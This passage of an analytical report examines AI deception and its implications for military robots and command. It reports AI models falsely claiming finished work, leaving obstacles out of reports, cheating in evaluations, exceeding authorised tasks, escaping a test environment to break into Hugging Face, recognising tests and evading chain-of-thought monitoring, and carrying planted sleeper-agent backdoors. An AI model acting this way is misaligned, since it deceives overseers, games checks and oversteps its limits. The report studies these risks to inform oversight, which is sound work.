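Other researchers reward a system for deceiving and let it learn how through training. Chen and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* calls this "deceptive reinforcement learning". In a typical problem, a vehicle must drive to one of several places without revealing which one to an observer, who can infer the destination from detours. Suppose the route so far has wasted 1 unit of effort if the vehicle is going to depot A and 3 units if it is going to depot B. In a standard model, the observer's odds in favour of A are e², or about 7 to 1. The vehicle can keep the odds even by heading for a point between the depots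 for as long as possible.

This fails if the observer learns from earlier journeys. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied repeated journeys. After each one, the observer receives the true destination and updates its network, while the vehicle's software receives the observer's prediction. If the software only reacts to each prediction, it is always adapting to an observer that has since changed. Cao and colleagues therefore trained it over series of journeys to start from routes that remain deceptive as the observer learns. In simulated grid worlds, it kept deceiving the observer after earlier methods had become much less effective, and its routes were only slightly less efficient. The developers chose deception as the goal here and used the observer's predictions directly in training.

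The US Office of Naval Research helped fund *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026), which extends deceptive path planning to several vehicles. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes three types of deception against an observer that infers goals from behaviour.

Drones can also use decoys to protect one another. *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wan, Cho and colleagues, 2026), partly funded by the US Army, simulates surveillance drones under electronic attack. The attacker prefers drones with strong radio signals because they are easier to overload with malicious messages. Decoys called "honey drones" therefore transmit more strongly than the surveillance drones to attract the attack, and report how the attacker is getting in. Because a stronger signal also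 drains the battery, the system uses reinforcement learning to find the best of ten power levels.

The software explicitly models its victim by estimating how the attacker perceives the situation. Wan and colleagues report that defences with decoys, called honey drones, achieve up to twice the mission performance of defences without them. They designed the decoys themselves, and the software learned only how strongly the decoys should transmit. It cannot use these choices to mislead the army that deploys it, because it adjusts signal strength and does not write reports.

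### When to expect learned deception

Wagner and Arkin also wrote a rule for deciding when a robot should deceive. The situation must involve conflict, meaning that what helps one party harms the other, and dependence, meaning that the deceiver's result depends on what the other party does. Of 1,000 randomly generated situations, 19.1 per cent met both requirements. Teammates with a shared goal do not meet them, because the truth helps both.

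The scoring rule used to train a robot can reward it for misleading its operator. If a supply run fails, the operator needs to know that the load is missing, but the robot can earn a point only by reporting "delivered". Developers can look for this problem before training begins by listing the failures that people need to know about and checking what an honest report of each would score.

Learned deception also becomes more likely when a system's score depends on how its behavior looks to the people judging it. In all the learned cases above, the system misled whoever could affect its score. The evader learned to feint at its pursuer, but it would have gained nothing by misleading its developers, because the simulator measured captures directly. People watching a screen scored the robot arm, and it learned to fool them. An air-combat program that earns points only for simulated kills also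 has little to gain by deceiving its developers. If they also train it on pilots' ratings of its reports, it could gain by writing reports that please the pilots, whether or not the reports are true.

To keep a machine from learning to send false reports, inspectors have to check often enough in every situation it can recognise. This is difficult in war, because visiting a drop-off point under drone attack is dangerous, but during exercises inspectors can check every delivery. If developers then freeze the network before deployment, so that it stops learning, rare checks at the front will not teach it to deceive. An army loses this protection if it keeps training its robots on unchecked reports from the front.

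Deception can raise a system's score in training when the system faces a conflict, is judged on appearances or is rarely checked. A system can also copy deception from people, as Cicero's language model may have done, even if deceiving does not raise its score. Newer language models could learn to deceive in either way.

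## Deception in current AI models and its bearing on military robots

Most recent evidence of deception by trained systems comes from language models. People now give these models long tasks, leave them to work, and then read the models' own reports of what they did. The tasks are mainly programming, web research and office work, so applying these findings to military robots requires further argument.

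### False reports of finished work

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 with a system card, a report on the model's safety tests. OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Its previous reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have completed tasks that it had not.

To estimate how common this was in ordinary use, OpenAI used a second AI system to monitor conversations representative of real traffic. The monitor examined the *chain of thought*, the working text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. It flagged 4.8 per cent of o3's responses and 2.1 per cent of GPT-5's.

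OpenAI also tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations. About 81 per cent of its flags were correct, and it caught 84 per cent of the deceptive cases. If it did equally well on ordinary traffic, it would flag 21 of every 1,000 GPT-5 responses, 17 of them correctly, and miss three deceptive ones, so the true rate of deception would be about 2 per cent. The rate could be lower, because a larger share of flags are false alarms when deception is rarer than in the test set, or higher, because some deception may leave no trace in the chain of thought.

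Many of these cases are minor. In one category, GPT-5 did worse than o3 because it omitted citations that its instructions required, often when there was nothing relevant to cite.

The rates were much higher when OpenAI put an obstacle in the models' way. When a web-browsing tool was broken, GPT-5 gave deceptive answers 11 per cent of the time and o3 61 per cent. In programming tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, such as missing network access, the rates were 17 per cent for GPT-5 and 47 per cent for o3. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images, they were 9 per cent for GPT-5 and 87 per cent for o3. Some of these answers may be ordinary hallucinations, but OpenAI thinks training can teach a model to trick fallible graders, much as the supply robot learned to send "delivered".

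GPT-5 improved largely because OpenAI trained it on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not finish them. Rewarding honest reports of failure evidently works to some extent on real models.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Later models have not improved steadily. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

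OpenAI has published very little about the size of the problem. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but does not name them. That description would fit a rise in false reports from 1 to 2 per cent or from 10 to 30 per cent.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a likely source of the difficulty. The model had become less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often when a task got hard, and OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. A model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle is more likely than one that stops to do something its user would have forbidden, and it then has more to disclose in its report.

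In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This is deception by omission if training favoured it because users approve of cleaner reports, but nobody outside OpenAI can check that. Either way, such a report misleads its reader in the same way as the robot that switched off its mine detector and truthfully reported finding no mines.

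### Cheating

Some models break the rules to get the required result. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has models search for a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network, under rules that limit which systems they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules without being prompted to cheat. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution and attacking machines that were not part of the task.

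The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the cheating rate for GPT-5.4, one of five models tested, at 14.1 per cent of runs. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* gives the count as 67 of 475 runs, compared with 37 for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI, the British institute that ran the tests, treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than weaker ones, and AISI concludes that training details matter a good deal.

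AISI had set up one test wrongly, making it impossible to complete. The model kept working on it and eventually tried to reach AISI's own systems from outside, which set off a security alert.

When AISI asked the models about their conduct, they did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, so AISI does not claim that they intended to deceive. Their chains of thought also often omitted the forbidden step. Establishing what such a model did therefore requires a record of its actions as well as its explanation.

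CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) reports that METR, an American nonprofit that tests advanced models, found cheating in at least one in six successes on its hardest tasks. At that rate, a model that appeared to complete 60 of 100 such tasks would have completed at most 50 honestly. The figure covers only successes on the hardest tasks, so it is not the rate at which models cheat overall.

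Newer results vary widely between developers. Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* gives rates of reward hacking measured by Gray Swan, an AI security company: 0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 test scenarios, 4.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A low rate of cheating does not guarantee candid reporting, since GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate in the comparison, yet OpenAI found that it left obstacles out of its reports more often than an earlier model.

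### Recognising a test

A good test result is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness of being evaluated for alignment in 14 per cent of samples.

GPT-5 was less deceptive overall in the samples where it was aware of being tested. Apollo first took this as evidence that the model was behaving well because it was being tested, but later withdrew that interpretation because the difference came from the test environments. If one test looks artificial and offers little reason to deceive, while another looks real and offers plenty, awareness and honesty will occur together across the two tests even if neither affects the other. Within single environments, Apollo found no consistent link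 between them.

Models' awareness of being tested has since become more common. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often in its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol had. Anthropic looks for awareness inside the model as well as in its text. Its threshold requires readouts from inside the model to link a concrete choice to the model's treatment of the situation as a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached this threshold, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models, but objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

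*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards. In an environment with a tempting forbidden shortcut, the model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. In most other environments, Fable 5.2 cheated at a rate near zero. In some of the exceptions it made false claims about the numbers in its own solution, and peralice at first believed the claims and suspected an error in the grading program. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

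OpenAI's study *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to safety-critical events, such as warnings, in a test and in comparable situations from real use. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, the models stated that they were being tested, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of real cases.

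The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. It measured whether they respected warnings, and models that guessed this succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Models that thought the warning was a planted malicious instruction they were supposed to resist succeeded 22.8 per cent of the time. Ignoring the warning was a reasonable response to the test they thought they were taking. Hsu and Arnesen confirmed this explanation by experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its score, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

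The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models which did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them even though it gave the wrong rate.

OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

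### The sceptics' case

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them from AISI, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. They argue that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions, and described behaviour in terms of human motives that the evidence did not establish.

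Their criticism applies well to some experiments. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave language models an invented transcript of a party game in which each model was secretly the leader of the Fascist team. The other players demanded to know its side. Telling the truth would probably lose the game, and nobody enforced the rule against lying. All 38 models lied at least once, in samples of 2 to 30 trials.

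"At least once" is an easy threshold to meet, because a model that lies in one trial out of ten has a 96 per cent chance of lying at least once in 30 trials. A more basic objection is that people are expected to lie in this game, and a player who confessed at once would be playing badly. The experiment shows that models can lie when a situation calls for it, but it is little evidence that they will lie to someone who has given them a job.

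In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI ran GPT-6 Astra without the standard OpenAI safeguards that ordinary users would have, and acknowledged that the model may have recognised the simulation, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. If it did, it may have treated the attack as a harmless part of the exercise.

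The evidence from real use is less worrying than the evidence from staged tests. GPT-5's rate of flagged deception in representative traffic was a fraction of its rate in the staged tasks, and the flagged cases included missing citations. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study respected warnings more often in real work than in tests. Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi criticises other parts of the company's assessment but tentatively agrees with that rating.

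### Why the objections do not settle it

A staged test can show what a model does under particular conditions, some of which are common in war, though the sceptics are right that it cannot measure how often the model misbehaves in general. OpenAI created its obstacles by breaking tools, cutting network access and withholding images. An enemy's jamming does much the same to a military system. For an army, the 11 per cent rate of deceptive answers with a broken tool may be a better guide than the 2 per cent rate in everyday conversations, most of which presumably involve no obstacle.

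Some of the misconduct had real targets. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, language models acting through software tools, escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test was scored. Later that month, AISI's agents took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times across 122 attempts at two cyber challenges, according to AISI figures quoted by Willison (2026).

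Both incidents began in tests of hacking ability, and AISI says that its conditions, with safety filters off, do not reflect how the public gets these models. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often models behave this way. But nobody scripted or requested the intrusions, so the objection that researchers wrote the misconduct into the scenario does not apply here. In AISI's simulations of GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, and a misunderstanding of the rules cannot explain those cases.

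The finding that models behave better in real use than in tests may not hold outside programming either. Hsu and Arnesen took their real cases from records of Codex, a programming tool. They explain the difference by what a model guesses about its situation, and a model in a military headquarters could guess differently. If a model behaves worse when it wrongly suspects a trick, one that correctly suspects a safety test may behave better than it will in service.

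### Language models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 329 turns in all. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against itself.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other side's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. They chose from a list of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which the models saw as descriptions without numbers. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model that had chosen the original action was told that this was an accident.

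Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled on 72 to 75 per cent of turns, and Gemini did so on half. Claude's pattern was the most suggestive of deception. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle range, where the nuclear threshold lies, it went further than it had signalled in 70 per cent of cases. Each model chose its signal and action on the same turn, so a change of plan cannot explain the difference, though it might explain some of Cicero's broken promises in Diplomacy.

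Payne's most dramatic example is weaker evidence of deception than it looks. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of one game, then launched a nuclear attack near the deadline. Its opponent had learned to ignore its threats, but on that turn GPT-5.2 accurately signalled the expanded nuclear campaign it chose. The accident rule then turned that campaign into all-out war.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it almost passive.

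These models deceived an adversary in a game that allowed bluffing, and they explained their reasoning in private notes that Payne could read. The study is evidence that these models can skilfully carry out something close to authorised deception, but it gives little reason to think that a model would mislead the leader it served. All the players were models, so the study does not directly compare them with people. Payne does cite an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

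No model ever chose any of the list's eight concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender, even when it was losing. This result may matter more to a commander who asks a model for advice, because a planning model with the same tendency could leave retreat out of the options it offers. The omission would be bias rather than deception unless training had favoured it for its effect on the reader, but the commander would still see a distorted set of choices.

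### Remotely controlled robots

The findings about language models do not apply to a robot that only carries out an operator's commands. The PackBot, the armed SWORDS robot and most of Ukraine's supply robots have no trained software that chooses actions or writes reports.

The exception lies outside the robot. If a brigade uses a language model to turn operators' notes into a daily summary, the model could leave out a failed delivery or describe it as complete. The operator would know the delivery had failed, but her commander, two levels up, would not.

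### Vision and flight networks

A network that tracks a lorry during the last seconds of a drone's flight outputs little more than a label, a position and a degree of confidence. It cannot write a false account of the mission. Researchers measured evaluation awareness in language models that contain a good deal of information about how developers test them, and that work provides no evidence that a small image network recognises an inspection. If such a network does worse in battle than on the test range, it has more likely made the same kind of mistake as the video-game agent that learned to run right.

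Cheating is a more relevant concern for networks that fly or steer. Reinforcement learning can teach a flight network to exploit a flaw in its simulator, such as a virtual missile that never misses at a certain angle. The feinting drone and the robot arm that only seemed to grasp are more informative about these networks than a system card, because the deception rates for GPT-5 or Claude cannot be applied to them.

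The checks do not work on such a network either, because testers cannot ask it whether it cheated and it produces no chain of thought to monitor. Testers have to compare its behaviour with independent measurements, for example by flying the same manoeuvre in a real aircraft.

### Language models that plan or give orders

The findings apply most directly when an army uses a language model to assign tasks to robots, interpret their data or report the results. Claude was reportedly used within Maven during the operations against Iran, and in March 2025 the Pentagon announced Thunderforge, a project to help military staffs plan campaigns with language-model agents. Both put the models in offices, where people handle the output before it reaches any machines.

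Developers have begun to build weapons systems directed by large AI models. Will Knight reported in Wired in February 2026 that Scout AI, an American start-up, had ordered a large model to destroy a truck. The model passed instructions to smaller models on a ground vehicle and on drones, and a drone blew up the truck. The company ran the demonstration on a prepared site, so it is weak evidence of how the system would perform in combat.

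Civilian experiments show how a language model can direct a robot. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Michael Ahn and colleagues at Google gave a wheeled robot with an arm a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. A language model scored how useful each skill would be as the next step towards the user's request, and a second network estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. The two scores were multiplied, and the robot performed the skill with the highest result, then repeated the process. In a mock kitchen it chose a correct sequence for 84 per cent of requests and carried out 74 per cent successfully.

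Newer models still perform poorly at physical work. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs had language models run a robot vacuum cleaner on household errands. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, against 95 per cent for people. Both studies measured competence, not how honestly models report failed errands. A model that fails often has more opportunities to misreport a failure.

Suppose a language model at a headquarters assigns 200 robot supply runs a day and reports the results. If one run in ten meets an obstacle on a quiet day, such as a lost link, and the model misreports 11 per cent of those, the rate for GPT-5 with a broken browsing tool, the commander would receive about two false reports. If jamming disrupts half the runs, she would receive 11, when she most needs to know which positions have ammunition. The rate for a military model could be much higher or lower than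 11 per cent, but the number of false reports would still rise with the number of obstacles.

Military models could also misjudge the scope of an instruction. Infobae reports that an agent at OpenAI once disabled security alerts because it thought they were covered by a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service. A planning model could make the same mistake with an order to keep radio silence and stop passing on warnings from its robots. The operator's screen would then show no sign of trouble, even though nobody had deceived anyone. If the model sent a robot outside its permitted zone, a separate limiter on the vehicle could still stop the robot.

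Hsu and Arnesen's result has a military counterpart. Enemies send false orders, so developers have good reason to train a planning model to resist them. A model that overgeneralizes from this training might treat a real order to halt as an enemy trick, but it would still score very well on tests of resistance to false orders.

Exercises are also easy to recognise because they use invented units, scripted events and simulated casualties. OpenAI has found that models can recognise even simulations based on real conversations from inconsistencies in the simulated tools' replies. An army could compare the model's reports with independent records from both exercises and operations, as Hsu and Arnesen did for warnings, but only where someone can safely check the deliveries.

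## Trust and command when a machine may deceive

When nobody can safely visit a drop-off point, a commander must decide how far to believe the message that the ammunition arrived. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its dependability warrants. If a supply robot delivers nine loads in ten, a commander with calibrated trust uses it routinely but arranges a second delivery for any position that would fall without ammunition. A commander who over-trusts the robot plans as though every load will arrive, while one who under-trusts it sends soldiers down the same road as a precaution, which exposes them to avoidable danger.

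*Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 studies related to autonomous weapons, describes some people who trust a machine too much, accepting its decisions even when they are unjust, and others who trust it too little, monitoring it constantly or overriding it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that users often expect too much of a new technology and may expect too little of it once it has improved.

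In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system indicated an American nuclear attack, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead. He was right, but one correct judgement does not prove that his trust in the system was calibrated, because an officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right. Judging calibration requires many cases in which somebody eventually learns whether the warning was true.

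*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) borrows a distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is reliable and capable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. People mostly want performance from machines. But a language model that reports on its own work must at least behave sincerely, because its users cannot measure its performance if it misleads them.

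### A four-step argument

The case for caution goes like this:

1. Commanders know a machine mainly through tests, reports and logs.
2. A machine able to deceive its own side can distort these.
3. Present tests cannot rule out that it will.
4. So commanders should limit their reliance on the machine by the harm it could do, not by its record alone.

The conclusion still allows people to use a machine that may deceive. A robot that has completed a thousand runs without incident could carry water with very little supervision, but that record would not justify letting it choose targets.

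The obvious objection to the opening premise is that commanders can get independent evidence. The unit waiting for ammunition can radio that nothing came. A data recorder with its own sensors, like the ones the Israelis attached to their Patriot batteries, produces a log that the machine's software cannot edit. The argument is much weaker where a commander has such sources, which is a good reason to pay for them.

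A commander has the fewest independent sensors when communications fail, which is when she most needs them to check a machine's reports. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. The US Navy wants language models on its warships that keep working when communications fail, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. A ship that is cut off has only its own sensors, and if a model summarises their data, the crew may see little that the model has not selected. Independent sensors are also better at checking events than advice. A camera can show that a lorry arrived, but not that a planning model left the best option off its list.

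The second premise is weak for narrow systems such as image networks, which do not write reports. CNAS observes that large language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing about goals, strategy and deception. The robot arm that only seemed to grasp an object fooled its evaluators without any model of them. It could not have invented another trick without more training, but a language model might. The premise therefore applies mainly to systems that write reports, choose what people see or can alter records, and hardly at all to most robots now in service.

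### Whether tests can rule deception out

The best-known evidence for the third premise comes from Anthropic's "sleeper agents" study. Researchers trained language models to behave normally until a particular trigger appeared, then tried to remove the hidden behaviour with standard safety training. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) recounts that every method failed, and that one of them, adversarial training, taught the models to conceal the behaviour better. In adversarial training, developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response.

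The same paper concludes from this that if developers cannot remove a deception they know about, they have little hope of removing one that arose by itself. That doesn't follow, because the researchers planted these faults deliberately and an accidental one may be more fragile. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers made a model misaligned by training it on insecure computer code, then fully suppressed the misalignment with 200 harmless examples. However, CNAS cites another Anthropic experiment in which ordinary safety training produced models that behaved well on prompts like those in the training but stayed misaligned on other tasks. The finding of full suppression also depends on tests, which could have missed some remaining misalignment.

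A tool that detected deception inside the model might avoid this problem, but someone would have to show that it works. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is hard. Researchers need examples in which they know the model is deceiving and not just mistaken. They can train a model to say false things, but it may learn a simple reflex, and a detector that catches reflexes could still miss a planned deception.

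A treaty once banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Arms inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, and that methods for reading a network's internals are not mature enough to convince all the experts.

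Tests cannot rule out failure in any machine. For an ordinary fault, testers can keep lowering the upper bound on the failure rate by running more trials, but more trials do not help with a fault that appears only when nobody is testing.

### What 200 clean trials are worth

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system has a hidden fault, and that the fault would show in 2 per cent of trials. The system then passes 200 trials. A sound system would always pass, while a faulty one would pass all 200 with a probability of 0.98 to the power of 200, or about 1.8 per cent. Bayes' theorem gives the updated chance of a fault:

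(0.1 × 0.018) / (0.1 × 0.018 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.002

The trials have reduced the chance from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, which is a very good return on 200 trials.

If a faulty system recognises 80 per cent of the tests and behaves well in them, only 40 trials can reveal the fault, and the system passes all of those about 45 per cent of the time. Passing then lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. If a faulty system recognises every test, it always passes, so the chance stays at 10 per cent.

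The commander sees 200 passes in each case and cannot tell from the record which case she is in. If she considers all three equally likely for a faulty system, her estimate after the trials should be about 5 per cent. Further trials of the same sort can never bring it below about 3.6 per cent, because they cannot rule out a fault that the system hides in every test. The trials also raise the chance that the fault, if there is one, is of this kind from a third to about two-thirds, because they mostly rule out faults that the system doesn't hide.

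All these numbers are invented, and she has least evidence for the initial 10 per cent. Still, the example shows why testers should work to make tests hard to recognise. If the faulty system recognised 20 per cent of the tests instead of 80, the same 200 trials would reduce her estimate of the chance of a fault to about 0.4 per cent. With the original tests, she would need 800 trials to reach that figure.

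If a model has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that shows in 2 per cent of runs, the expected rate is one bad run in 1,000. But that average combines a 95 per cent chance of no bad runs with a 5 per cent chance of 20 in every 1,000. If 200 robots use copies of the model, either all of them have the fault or none do. An army could tolerate that risk in its water deliveries, but not in a system that several brigades rely on at once to know which of their positions are safe. This is the main reason to set limits by possible harm.

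### Armies already rely on people who can lie

Soldiers and officials sometimes deceive their superiors, and armies function anyway. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that the US government should treat AI models much as it treats people with access to secrets. It cites the example of Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who gave counterintelligence information to a foreign power and concealed his actions for decades.

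This long experience mostly supports the argument's conclusion. Even after an analyst has served ten blameless years, governments restrict what that person can see, monitor activity on classified networks and continue vetting. Hanssen's case also shows that a clean record is weak evidence of loyalty when the person knows how investigators work.

Pistillo and colleagues go too far when they call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. A disloyal analyst is one person, while a faulty model may be in use in hundreds of offices. An analyst also fears prison. But testers can put a model through a thousand versions of the same situation from an identical starting point and record everything it writes, which they could never do with a human spy such as Robert Hanssen.

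### Deceiving the enemy but not the operator

Developers of civilian models try to make them honest with everyone, but an army's planning model may have to design a feint, keep a secret from a user without clearance, and then give its own commander a truthful account of both. CNAS describes the aim as secrecy, deception and rule breaking in authorised contexts "without those behaviors bleeding into unauthorized ones". It calls this meaningfully harder than ordinary alignment, because the right behaviour depends on who is asking and what they have authorised.

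There is good evidence that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that dishonesty can emerge when as little as 1 per cent of the training examples are misaligned. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that training on flawed data raised dishonesty across different subjects, and that reducing the share of flawed data helped only partly. Training on responses that biased users preferred had a similar effect. An army that trained a model on its officers' approval could also make it more dishonest if the officers preferred good news.

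Misalignment sometimes spreads less broadly. In one experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become misaligned in general, but they did become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, the two changes an army would least want.

None of this involved permission. The closest evidence comes from *Shallow Beliefs*, in which Jose and Stastny (2026) taught a language model to cheat and varied what it learned about whether cheating was allowed. They gave it 103 programming problems whose automatic checks were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the checks ran or by writing in the expected answers. After reinforcement learning, it cheated almost every time.

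Jose and Stastny then looked for misconduct in other situations. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would monitor its thinking. In another, it could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. Models that had learned to cheat without permission scored clearly higher for misalignment across the whole set of tests. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in this case, the models still learned to cheat but scored about the same as models that had never learned it.

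The same permission to cheat did not reduce misalignment when models received it through training documents. Before the reinforcement learning, Jose and Stastny trained some models on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. These models said they approved of cheating and defended this view in debate. Yet after learning to cheat, they were more misaligned than models that had received no permission. Their lowest misalignment score across four training runs was 0.37, while the highest for the models without permission was 0.36.

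If military deception worked the same way, the danger would come from rewarding a model for deception without stating that a commander had authorised it, rather than from the permission itself. Developers who train a model to plan feints should then specify the order and the enemy in each exercise, and should not expect the model to learn the difference between authorised and unauthorised deception from reading doctrine. They also could not check whether it had learned this by asking it, because the models trained on documents gave the approved answers.

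An experiment about programming is limited evidence for this. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by other researchers that found no measurable benefit from stating permission. None of the researchers in these experiments trained a model to deceive an enemy and then measured whether it deceived its commander. CNAS notes that there has been little research on how military settings affect misbehaviour in general. An army could run such an experiment fairly cheaply by training two copies of a model in a wargame, one with explicit orders to deceive and one without, and comparing how truthfully each reports its own losses.

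Even a model that deceives only when authorised would be open to attack, because it must be able to tell a genuine authorisation from a forged one. An enemy who could imitate the order might cause it to hide information from its own headquarters.

### Faults that an enemy plants

An enemy could also plant the deception by tampering with the training data or the model itself. The sleeper agents are a laboratory version of this. To a commander, a planted fault may look the same as one that arose in training, and CNAS points out that many of the same tools apply to both.

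Tests are more likely to find an accidental fault than one planted by an enemy. An accidental fault shows whenever the conditions that produce it occur, and varied tests may include those conditions. An enemy picks a trigger that tests will miss. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10 million billion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need over 300 years to try them all. If the chance of such a fault was 10 per cent before testing, 200 clean trials would leave it at practically 10 per cent.

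An enemy who plants a fault can also choose when it appears, whereas an accidental fault might spoil a delivery on any day. The planted fault could stay dormant for two years and then affect every copy on the first morning of an invasion.

Accidental faults are worse in other respects. An army can make tampering harder by guarding the data, restricting access to the model and vetting the people who work on it, but these measures do not prevent faults that arise in ordinary training. CNAS adds that such faults may become more serious as models become more capable. A log of what went into the training would help investigators with both kinds of fault, and CNAS recommends developing cryptographic methods that would let a company prove facts about its training without revealing trade secrets.

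### The case for accepting imperfect alignment

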